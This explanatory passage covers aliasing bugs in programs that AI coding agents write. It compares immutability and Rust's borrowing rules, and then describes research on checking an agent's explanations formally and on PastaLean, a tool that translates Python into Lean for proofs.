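Sharing an object is harmless if nothing can change it. If the default hosts were an empty tuple, which is Python's immutable version of a list, then `a["hosts"].append("x")` would raise an exception. The agent would have to build a new tuple for `a` instead, which would leave `b` unchanged.

Building a new collection for each of 10,000 added hosts copies about 50 million references in total, although some languages have immutable collections that avoid most of this copying. Immutability also has to cover every level of the data. The email address in the profile example is already an immutable string, and the error happens because the dictionary around it can change. If the program was supposed to share a registry, separate immutable versions introduce the opposite error, in which one part keeps using an old copy.

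Rust, a language designed for memory safety, restricts the combination of sharing and change. At any moment, a value can have either one reference that allows changes or any number that allow only reading. The compiler rejects this code:

```rust
let mut hosts: Vec<String> = Vec::new();
let a = &mut hosts;
let b = &mut hosts;          // error: hosts is already borrowed
a.push("x".to_string());
```

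A direct Rust translation of the configuration example would also avoid the bug, because cloning an ordinary Rust structure copies the lists inside it. However, the Rust compiler also rejects some correct programs, which programmers then have to rearrange.

Some programs need shared data that can change, so Rust provides `Rc<RefCell<...>>`, which lets several owners hold one object and checks the rule at run time instead. The program stops only if two conflicting uses overlap, so it can add a host through one owner and later read it through another. An agent that used this type to satisfy the compiler could therefore recreate the original bug. Programmers also sometimes store objects in a list and refer to them by position, and the compiler doesn't treat two equal positions as aliases.

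### Checking a model's explanation

When an agent explains why a change is safe, a program can check parts of the explanation. Sistla and colleagues propose a method in which a model turns the explanation into formal claims, and a logic program then tests whether those claims are enough to establish the property in question.

The method was tested on 20 cases in which a sanitizer had found a use of an uninitialized variable, and on 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent. It confirmed the agent's reasoning in 13 of the sanitizer cases. On the equivalence questions, the agent gave 8 wrong answers, and the method caught 6 of them. The agent used Gemini models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may make fewer or different mistakes.

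The agent's errors fell into three groups: misreading what the code does, overlooking a case, and guessing how library functions behave. In one example, it assumed from their names that `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` were opposites. It kept getting the answer wrong even after being given both definitions.

The method handles overlooked cases best, because the logic program can require the explanation to cover each one. Its main weakness is that it doesn't check the claims against the code. Sistla and colleagues leave that check to future work. Suppose an agent claims that `copy()` gives each configuration its own list, and concludes that changing one configuration's list can't affect the other's. The explanation would pass even if the claim were false, because the conclusion follows from the claim.

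### Proving a program correct

A proof closes this gap if it is about the program as written. *PastaLean* (Gupta, Markopoulos and Gadgil, 2026) presents a tool that translates Python into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The tool uses a fixed set of rules because a language model might silently correct a bug while translating. It handles more than 92% of the programs in two common sets of Python problems and over 98% in another.

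Aliasing causes trouble for the default translation. The paper gives an example with a simple counter:

```python
a = Counter()
b = a
b.inc()
b.inc()
print(a.get())   # Python prints 2
```

By default, PastaLean treats `b = a` as making a copy, so both increments go to the copy and the translated program returns 0. Copying keeps proofs simple and is correct as long as each object has only one name. The `--heap` option adds an explicit map from addresses to objects. With it, `b = a` copies an address, so both names refer to the same counter and the program returns 2.

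Gupta and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a translation error would turn incorrect Python into correct Lean. Aliasing looks like an exception. If the default translation treated the shallow copy the same way, each configuration would get its own list, and someone could prove that the two configurations never affect each other. The proof would be valid, but the Python program would still send one configuration's hosts to the other. Users therefore need to recognize when a program shares mutable objects, or turn on `--heap` whenever they are unsure.

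With the heap in place, a specification lists the objects a function may touch, and the proof system treats everything else as unchanged. A reviewer of the profile page would want that guarantee, but the proofs take work. PastaLean's automatic search completed only 8 of 164 proof attempts on one of the problem sets, and a person or a model has to finish the rest.

Someone also has to write the specification, and PastaLean doesn't check that it expresses what the user wanted. The shallow copy also satisfies a specification that only requires `make_config` to return a dictionary with both keys. The specification has to state that adding a host to one configuration leaves every other one unchanged to rule out the bug, and writing that condition takes the same insight as writing the test with two configurations.
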